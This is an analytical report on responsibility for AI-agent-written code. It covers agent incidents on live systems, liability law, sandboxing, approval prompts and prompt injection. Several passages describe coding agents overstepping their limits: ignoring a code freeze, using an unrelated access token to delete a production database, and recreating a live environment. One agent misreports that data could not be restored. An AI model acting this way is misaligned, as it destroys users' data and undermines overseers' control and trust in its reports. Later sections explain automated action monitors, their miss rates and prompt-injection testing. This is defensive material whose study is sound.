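Software for nuclear engineering has stricter rules about who may check code. Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory used agents to extend TMAP8, an open-source program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion energy systems. They follow NQA-1, an American quality standard for the nuclear industry. Under their rules, whoever directs the agent is the author and bears full responsibility, however much of the code the agent wrote. A different person must then verify the work. Another AI system may help improve it first but cannot replace that person.

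The laboratory's rule treats the person who directs an agent as the author of its code. In ordinary practice, a developer who asks an agent for a fix and then reads the result may think of herself as its reviewer. If she also merges it, only one person has examined the change, and she may be inclined to see what she asked for. Under the rule, her reading counts as part of writing the code, so someone else still has to review it.

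The agents' mistakes show why another person can help. In one test case, an agent had to implement a published model of how tritium escapes from a ceramic. It repeated the original paper's omission of a term for tritium released as damage in the material heals, so the program overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Automated checks alone did not reveal the error, and people found it through critical review and extensive testing. In the other case, an agent had to read data points off a graph. It ignored some points and invented others without expressing any doubt, and the researchers eventually had to do the job by hand.

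A second agent might have found these errors, but it might also have relied on the same faulty paper. A human reviewer can make that mistake too, and the study did not compare human reviewers with agents. It covers only two test cases, in a program used for research rather than reactor control.

A developer with little prior knowledge of the physical model finished in about six hours what had taken an experienced contributor four or five days. Bhave and colleagues stress that this was not a controlled comparison. If the comparison is roughly right, agents let people take responsibility for work outside their expertise, which makes the second person's knowledge more important.

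### Accountable in name only

A person who takes responsibility for code she does not understand offers little of what accountability is meant to provide. When the code fails, she can take the blame, but she can't explain the failure and may not know where to start repairing it.

Osmani (2026) gives an example from his own work in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*. While running several agents at once, he had one add a feature for marking favourites. The tests passed, the feature seemed fine in the browser, and he merged it. A few days later, he wanted to adjust a visual effect and found he could not explain how the feature worked. He owned the project and had approved the change, but he had to go through the code step by step before he could guide the agent.

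Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that human operators of automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In software, people may be tempted to blame whoever clicked "approve". Amazon's dispute over blame for an outage shows that people can disagree about whether a tool or an employee failed.

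Suppose a developer can carefully read 400 lines of code an hour and has two hours a day to do it. If her agents produce 4,000 lines a day, she can read a fifth of them. Requiring her to sign for all 4,000 will not give her time to read the rest. The firm could slow the agents down, as Osmani suggests when review falls behind, or assign more reviewers. It could also decide to rely on tests for low-risk code. In that case, the manager who made the decision should answer for failures that careful reading would have prevented.

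This objection defeats a rule that requires only a signature, but not the kernel's rule that contributors must be able to defend what they submit, which a maintainer can test by asking questions. A firm could do the same by occasionally asking the owner of a merged change to explain it without the agent's help. Osmani would have failed that test and found out before he needed to change the code.

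### When the firm pays

An employer or AI supplier could bear the consequences instead of an individual, as employers usually do already for financial losses. A customer who is charged too much tax on a gift card asks the shop for a refund, not the developer who approved the faulty code change. Customers can therefore be compensated without a named person being responsible for each change, although someone still has to find the fault and explain it.

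AI suppliers usually accept much less of the risk. Their standard business terms typically don't guarantee that the output is correct, and often limit liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If the shop pays $3,000 a year for its agent and a tax error costs it $150,000, such a limit would leave it with at least 98% of the loss. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have offered business customers some protection against copyright claims over AI output, but that would not cover a tax error. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

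Professional liability policies for technology firms commonly cover customers' claims over faulty software, and cyber policies cover some of the costs of a security breach. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A firm that ships agent-written code should check whether its policies contain one.

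Two European Union laws put responsibility on the firm that supplies the software, whether a person or an agent wrote it. One of them, the new Product Liability Directive, as adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the case is technically very complex, a court may presume the defect or the causal link. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. A manufacturer cannot avoid this liability through its contract with the customer.

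The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. They include designing products securely, checking components from other suppliers and fixing flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Both laws largely exempt volunteers who share open-source code outside any business, but a firm that builds that code into a commercial product is responsible for it.

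Neither law would cover the gift-card mistake, because the shop does not sell software and its customers lost only money. Ordinary consumer and tax law would apply instead. But if a company sold software for insulin pumps and an agent's change made a pump deliver the wrong dose, an injured patient could claim against the company without finding out who or what wrote the faulty line.

A firm will find its duties under the two laws easier to meet if a named person is responsible for every change, though neither law requires this. Someone has to recognize within hours whether a reported attack affects the product, and someone has to be able to repair the code years after an agent wrote it. An agent can help with both, but it cannot take over the firm's legal duties if the repair fails.

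## What failures on live systems show about agents and people

Coding agents have deleted live data that nobody had asked them to touch, so reviewers have some reason to fear an agent's rare mistakes. But people and ordinary updates have caused far larger outages, and there are no good public figures on whether an agent does more damage than a person with the same access. In each of the three best-known cases, the agent reportedly took a destructive step that its permissions allowed. The firms added safeguards afterwards, and there is little sign that they or their customers gave up on agents.

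### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The system was under a "code and action freeze", which meant nothing live should change. Fortune reports that the agent ran commands anyway and deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

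The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. He recovered it manually. If he had believed the agent, its wrong answer might have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Lemkin later said he now knew to challenge what an AI told him.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and wrote that this should never be possible. The agent's explanation, that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, is much weaker evidence because the agent produced it only afterwards, in reply to Lemkin's questions.

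The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent. A technical barrier between the development and production databases would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent did, and Replit introduced one afterwards. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption at AWS

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses internally and sells to customers of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole setup in which the system ran, and service was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper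 also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. These engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default.

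These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both describe an engineer with a great deal of access, so the excessive permissions are well established. Amazon also accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence. It called the interruption "brief" but didn't give a different duration. The claim that Kiro deleted the environment rests on anonymous sources, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it.

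The Financial Times also reported an incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon's correction does not establish whether an AI tool contributed.

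Amazon has a commercial reason to defend Kiro, which it sells. Its employees may have had their own reasons to criticise it, since management wanted 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

After the December interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder argues that this fits poorly with the "user error" explanation. But peer review is also a sensible response to an engineer's mistake, so the change is weak evidence about what Kiro did.

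### Amazon's shopping site and the disputed sign-off rule

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document, written for a meeting, that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents. The Financial Times, which saw two versions, reported that the reference had been removed before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, reportedly wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

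Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, which also drew on the Financial Times, reports Treadwell saying that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes before deployment. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

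Another report may partly reconcile the two accounts. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon that covered 335 critical systems and required two reviews before deployment. If the two-review rule applied to every change, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while giving AI-assisted changes more scrutiny than before. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the Financial Times reported a rule specifically about AI.

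The wiki case also shows that these failures are hard to classify. A person took the harmful action on bad advice from an AI tool, which had relied on a page that people had failed to update.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS sells software to car rental firms. On 25 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, described how an agent had deleted the company's production database the day before. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account a few days later. Together, they give this sequence:

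1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It ran into a problem with mismatched credentials.
3. It looked for another way in and found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.
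4. The agent used the token to request the deletion of a storage volume. Railway's system obeyed at once, without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the production database.
5. The backups that Crane could see disappeared as well, which left him with a copy that was three months old.

Crane is the only source for the task, the credential problem and the deletion's nine-second duration. Railway independently confirmed the most important points. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that the deletion ran immediately. He also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make clear how much access each kind gave.

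PocketOS got its data back. Early coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), appeared before the recovery and described months of lost data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact. Railway keeps separate backups in case a data centre fails, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

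PocketOS still had a 30-hour outage, and Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The AI-generated entry in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" but omits the recovery, so anyone who counted incidents from such entries would record a permanent loss that did not happen.

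Other Railway customers could not count on the same outcome. In May, a customer, docrocket-mad, posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* on Railway's forum, asking for help after deleting production data. A reply said the company could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

PocketOS also had a written rule against this sort of action, but its wording did not quite cover this case. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent's later "confession", which cites an instruction never to run destructive git commands without an explicit request. Git tracks changes to code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway. A colleague would probably have understood that the rule covered the database too, but it seems unwise to rely on an agent to do so.

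### Why the agent and the access can both be at fault

The deletion at PocketOS required both the agent's mistake and overly broad access, though people often present these as competing explanations. The database would have survived if the agent had stopped and asked about the mismatched credentials, or if the token had worked only for web domains.

An invented example shows why both the permissions and who uses them matter. Suppose 5% of a firm's accounts shouldn't be able to delete live systems but can. Engineers using these accounts wrongly delete something in one task out of 100,000, and agents do so in one out of 10,000. If engineers and agents each do a million tasks, spread evenly over all the firm's accounts, each group does 50,000 tasks with the excessive access. The firm should expect about 0.5 wrongful deletions by engineers and five by agents. Correcting the permissions would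 prevent all of them, so the access was wrong. Until the firm corrects them, a task is ten times as likely to lead to a wrongful deletion when an agent does it.

Amazon is therefore right that a manual action could have caused the same problem, but that leaves open how often people and agents would cause it. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

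People also confuse one environment with another, much as the agent did at PocketOS. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, meant to clear a standby database and deleted the live one instead. GitLab lost about six hours of data.

Abdelwahab argues that agents still differ from people in some ways. A person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. A person who notices a mistake also tends to stop and ask for help rather than keep going, as an agent tends to do. The argument seems plausible, but Railway has an interest in it. Each party mainly blamed something other than its own product or conduct. Cooper called the culprit a "rogue customer AI", Crane blamed Railway more than the agent, and Amazon, which makes Kiro, blamed the access.

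### The outages of November 2026

Several much larger failures occurred within a week in November 2026, and none was publicly attributed to an agent acting on a live system. The table draws on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), *The whole internet screams at once* (Gioino, 2026), and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

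| Organisation | What stopped working | Stated cause | Link to patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Email and other office services, for almost 24 hours | Two bugs, one of them in a network fix from the summer | Unknown; Microsoft did not explain the purpose of the fix |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | All US departures, for more than four hours | Router problem at a site where a contractor had been installing a new router (initial finding) | No specific evidence |
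| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Payments and access to accounts | Software bug | Reported by a senator's office and unnamed sources |
| Apple, 17 November | App Store, Apple Pay and other services | Faulty internal update | No specific evidence |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Internal network for classified information | Problem during routine maintenance | Stated publicly by the director of national intelligence |

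The companies and the government said they had no evidence that a cyberattack caused these outages. Microsoft also ruled out "AI / agents" as the cause of its own.

The popular explanation is that AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that firms rush out patches without testing them properly. The evidence for this is strongest in the NSA's case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after an alert in October had left some systems unable to "come back up". He has access to the facts, though he didn't publish a technical report.

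The evidence about the banks is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the banks as well as at the NSA (*A failure of implementation*, 2026). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives had told Congress the same thing. The Sun relied on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc's outlet had not verified its report. JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug.

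Firms now have far more patches to install. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed. With so many patches, even a very small chance of each one breaking something could lead to several outages, whether agents or people wrote the patches.

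### The PHP flaws

The October alert that Clayton mentioned concerned PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

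People probably wrote the flawed code, since PHP dates from the 1990s, but the available reports do not confirm this. If people did write it, the case is evidence that human authors and human checks are not enough to make code safe. Many people could already read PHP's public source code, and the researchers found the flaws with the help of AI. But finding a flaw is a separate job from safely installing the fix on thousands of different systems, and the NSA seems to have had trouble with the installation.

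The companies have not said who or what wrote the faulty lines behind the November outages, and AI now writes a large share of new code, so it would also be wrong to count all the outages as failures of human-written software. Microsoft has said that agents did not cause its outage, but that may not rule out that an AI tool helped write the fix.

### Whether outages are becoming more common

Downdetector, a site where people report that an app or website isn't working, received 6.4 million US reports in the week ending 17 November, four times as many as usual. Mark Giles, research director at its parent company, told Gioino that the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence".

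A rough calculation supports him. Downdetector defines a large outage as more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day, and these happen slightly more than once a week on average. If they happened independently at 1.1 a week, about 2.6% of weeks would have four or more, which is about one week a year. The November week had four, and two other weeks in the past year had more. That is somewhat more clustering than chance alone would produce, but one of those weeks was Christmas, when many services are unusually busy.

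Apart from the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's US and UK data have fallen since about 2022. AI's share of new code rose a great deal over the same period, so AI-written code has not produced an obvious wave of large consumer outages. It may still have caused some, and better backup systems and monitoring may have hidden the effect. Downdetector's data also does not record causes, and it would miss most failures at small business suppliers such as PocketOS.

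### Surveys that count AI-related outages

A survey of engineering leaders gives far more alarming results. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 leaders said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. All of them worked at large American or British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the sponsor was Undo, which sells debugging tools. An outside firm, Coleman Parkes, carried out the survey, but Undo still benefits if AI-generated code appears hard to debug.

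The vague wording matters more than the sponsor. "Linked to" could cover a bug in code that an AI wrote, a person's mistake after bad AI advice, or an AI tool that happened to be in use at the time. An "incident" could be anything from a slow page to a day without payments. Another result, that more than nine in ten leaders had seen problems reach production, counts inefficient code together with serious defects.

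The 81% is also a share of organisations, not of changes. Suppose each organisation deploys 1,000 AI-assisted changes a month, or 6,000 in six months, and each change has the same chance p of causing an incident. The share of organisations with at least one incident is then 1 − (1 − p)^6000, which equals 81% when p is about one in 3,600. With only 100 changes a month, p would have to be about one in 360. The survey result is therefore compatible with AI-assisted code that rarely fails and with code that fails ten times as often.

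There was no matching figure for incidents linked to code that people wrote without AI. At large companies with complex software, that figure might well be above 81% too.

The leaders also said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams had fully understood it. This is an estimate from managers, who may not know exactly what their engineers understand. If the estimate is roughly right, many teams would struggle to explain and repair a failure quickly.

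### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security, collects 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. This count can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody has published a credible total of the agent actions that could have caused harm. If agents had taken a million such actions, the rate would be about one in 5,300, but if they had taken a billion, it would be about one in 5.3 million.

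The number of failures is also uncertain. Crane's post about PocketOS received more than 6.8 million views, and a post about an engineer who deleted a small company's database by hand would probably attract fewer. The extra attention makes agents look worse than people. But firms can keep agent failures private, and the public learned about Kiro only because employees spoke to a newspaper.

Even a reliable failure rate for agents would need to be compared with the rate for people doing similar tasks with similar access. A firm that gives its agents the riskiest database work could see more deletions from them than from its engineers, even if the agents were less likely to make a mistake on any given task.

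A single case is still enough to show what can go wrong. In the Replit case, an instruction not to change anything failed, and in the PocketOS case, an agent found and used a password meant for something else. A firm that assumed either could not happen can correct its arrangements without knowing how often such failures occur. It cannot use these cases to decide whether replacing the agent with a person would make its systems safer.

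### Agent incidents since May 2026

Similar reports have continued, though several rest mainly on the word of the person affected:

- In May, a Railway customer, siriuswitje (2026), in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, wrote that Railway's own agent had replaced a volume holding 433 MiB of data with an empty one during a recovery attempt. The customer didn't know whether the original still existed.
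- In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, a Russian report whose title means "The database is destroyed. It's my fault". Backups restored only part of the data.
- In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, as TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relates. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains the cause. A junction is a Windows folder that actually points to another folder, so a program that deletes the contents of one can erase files somewhere else.
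- In October, an unsupervised agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television series from a server weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

The July case resembles PocketOS but involved a newer model, so better models have not eliminated this kind of mistake, though they may have made it much rarer. Agents do far more work than they did a year ago, so the number of reports could rise even while the risk of each action falls.

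In most of these cases, the agent seems to have been wrong about what it was deleting, which is a different weakness from writing poor code. A developer who reads every line of an agent's pull requests would not catch this mistake, because the agent acts on the files or database directly.

### Whether incidents reduce trust

The firms mostly changed what their systems allow. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those that programs request, and also delays the deletion of backups. Its website already had such a delay, but the route the agent used had none. Replit separated its databases, and AWS required peer review. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about what they would change after the PocketOS deletion.

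There is little sign that use fell after these incidents. Crane told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day. Lemkin described his experience with Replit as part of a long journey, and thought apps built this way would eventually be ready for many commercial uses. In Stack Overflow's surveys, use of agents at work nearly doubled between 2025 and April 2026, by which time the Replit and Kiro cases were public. But use might have grown faster without the incidents, and news reports are less likely to include people who quietly gave up on agents.

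People can also keep using agents while trusting them less. TechTarget cites a Sonar survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. An alarming news story may lower the trust these developers report without changing how they work.

The founders' reactions differ from the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. Crane and Lemkin saw much worse errors than a bad forecast and kept using agents, possibly because they could change the conditions under which the agent worked. In the later forecasting experiment, this kind of control also made people more willing to use a model. An agent also offers larger benefits than a slightly better forecast, and a founder with a small team may have no affordable alternative.

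Crane's explanation was "I thought we were protected." The deletion seems to have changed his opinion of the safeguards more than of AI. In terms of Mayer and colleagues' model, a 48-hour delay on deletions lowers the perceived risk, so Crane can sensibly keep using an agent he trusts no more than before.

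## How permissions and sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do

A technical limit can stop an agent from doing damage even when the agent has misunderstood its task. A written instruction cannot guarantee this. Narrower credentials alone would probably have prevented the losses at Replit, AWS and PocketOS. But limits make work slower and less convenient, users switch many of them off, and an agent that repairs a live system needs some access to it.

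### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

An instruction works only if the agent interprets it as its author meant and gives it priority over finishing the task. Replit's agent ignored a freeze, and the rule at PocketOS did not quite cover what the agent did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's abilities. A technical limit doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. If the online shop's agent logs in to the orders database with a read-only account, the database rejects a delete command whatever the agent's reason for sending it.

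Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws a similar distinction. Training, prompts and automated checks affect what an agent tends to do, while the environment it runs in determines what it can do. Anthropic divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could cause. It says that better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance, while the possible damage has grown as firms give agents more access. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, and the shop responds by letting it change ten times as many customer records at once, the expected damage is five times as high.

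Instructions are still useful because they can express things that access rules can't. A database can block all discounts, but it can't block only the silly ones. The shop should use technical limits for whatever the agent must never do, and instructions for choices within those limits.

### Six limits and their costs

**File isolation** restricts which folders an agent can read or change. It usually comes from a sandbox, an enclosed environment with technical limits on what the agent can read, change or contact. When the operating system enforces the sandbox, the limits also apply to any program the agent starts. An agent that deletes the wrong files during a clean-up can then destroy the project it is working on, but not the developer's other files.

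Sandboxing stops some ordinary tools from working. Docker, a tool for packaging software, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and some git merges fail because they touch protected files. Firms can sometimes choose a milder restriction. For example, Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, has a setting that lets it read and change files but not delete them.

**A network allow-list** names the outside servers that an agent's commands may contact. It can stop an agent from sending customer data to a stranger or downloading malicious software. But the agent also can't install a new software library until someone approves the server that hosts it. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database programs can't connect even to an approved server, because they don't use the intermediary that checks each connection.

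A list of approved sites offers little protection if it is too broad. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as granting capabilities, since approving a site means approving everything an agent can do there. For example, a site that a firm approves for downloads may also accept uploads.

**Narrow, short-lived credentials** give an agent access only to the systems its task requires and expire soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any credentials in the agent's environment, so it is safer to keep the important ones outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a web version of Claude Code in which the agent receives only a limited credential for git. A separate service outside the sandbox checks that the agent is changing only the permitted branch (a separate line of work in the codebase), then attaches the real credential and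 passes the request on. However, someone has to create and renew many more credentials, and one that expires overnight can halt a long job.

**Separation of test from production** means giving each its own databases and credentials. It protects against an agent that is wrong about which environment it is working in. In March 2026, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, had been building a new website on the same infrastructure as the course platform, and the agent was trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. To separate the two, he would have had to pay for a second set of servers. Separation can also make tests less realistic, because invented customer data may not reveal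 faults that real data would, while a copy of the real data needs the same protection as the original.

**Requiring approval for irreversible actions** makes the agent wait until a person agrees. This is useful when the agent needs to be able to delete things but should rarely do so. It interrupts people, and it only works if they read the request. A delay, such as the 48 hours that Railway now imposes on deletions, gives people time to notice a mistake without anyone having to judge the action in advance.

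**Backups that the agent cannot reach** limit the loss when the other safeguards fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping the means of recovery outside the "failure domain", which is everything that a single failure can destroy. With hourly backups in a separate account, the shop would lose at most about an hour of orders, but it would have to pay for the storage and practise restoring the data.

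A backup is also less useful if only a supplier can restore it. Railway told Chandler that much of PocketOS's wait happened because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the case. Grigorev got his data back within 24 hours, after paying AWS for faster support. Afterwards he added safeguards outside the agent: he made more backups in more places, tested every day that he could restore them, and turned on protection against deletion.

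### What Claude Code, Codex and Kiro do by default

Anthropic's Claude Code mainly relies on automated checks of the agent's actions. In August 2026, this "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, replacing prompts that asked the user to approve commands. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no check. For most other actions, a second AI model decides whether the action looks harmful and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's own comments, so those comments cannot influence its decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

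Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it is off by default. Once a user turns it on, commands can change files only in the project and a few other folders, and the list of servers they are approved to contact starts empty. Commands can still read almost the whole computer, including any files containing passwords that the user hasn't protected. The sandbox covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and connections to outside tools run with the user's full access.

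Users can exempt particular commands from the sandbox or turn off its file limits. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's documentation. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, the operating system involved in September's reported loss of 48,000 files. Administrators can make the sandbox compulsory and lock many of its settings.

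According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* in June 2026, Codex runs by default in a sandbox with no network access and can change files only in the current workspace. It has to ask before it edits anything else or uses the network. The cloud version installs the necessary software with network access and any required passwords, then removes the passwords and normally disconnects the network before the agent starts work.

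A Codex user can turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox, or turn off both with a single setting that OpenAI labels dangerous and recommends against. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes stricter rules for the company's own staff. The company allows only the sandboxed modes, lets Codex contact expected servers and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its documentation also advises users to make secret files unreadable to Codex and to allow specific commands when they need an exception, which is often better than widening access (OpenAI).

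Amazon gives less detail about Kiro's defaults. It told Techzine that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that Kiro asks before taking any others (*AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*). Even a cautious default does little to protect a firm that gives its engineers more access than it realises, as AWS did in December.

### Approval prompts that people do not read

Approval requests may be a weaker safeguard than they seem, because people approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier that year. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user should approve 99.9% of them.

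A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

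The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that it missed. Together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands and missed 110, so adding testers to the automated check would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product and wanted to show that auto mode was safe. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer might look more carefully at a command that could wipe her own firm's orders. But the testers were professionals who knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if real users were three times as attentive, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

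The automated check did slightly worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

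Many users had already stopped relying on permission prompts. According to figures Anthropic published in August, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An automated check gives these users more protection, but Anthropic concedes that it could give less to someone who carefully reads every request.

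Sandboxes reduce the number of permission prompts, because an agent needs less supervision when it can't reach much. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut these prompts by 84%. If people pay less attention with every prompt they see, developers may also read the remaining ones more carefully, though Anthropic did not test this.

People seem to pay attention to some requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan only because they want a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, a developer can judge a plan such as "recalculate tax on all past gift-card orders" more easily than the fortieth command needed to carry it out.

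### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the planting of text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow instructions from someone other than its user. An agent receives its user's request, the project's files and any web pages it opens as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a web page for part of the request. If the shop's agent reads customer complaints to find bugs, an attacker could write a complaint that contains instructions for the agent. A human developer would find the complaint odd and ignore the instructions.

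Recent models resist such attacks much better than early ones did. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested 72 attack scenarios ten times each in a study that Anthropic commissioned. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.8% succeeded with automatic review and 19% with full access. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI has updated its automatic review. The tests also left out the protections built into the companies' own browser tools, so the results are a weak guide to how the two products compare now.

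The perfect score also doesn't rule out failures. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If repeated attempts at the same scenario nearly always end the same way, there are effectively only 72 tests, and the rate could be as high as 4%. Attackers can also try approaches the test didn't include.

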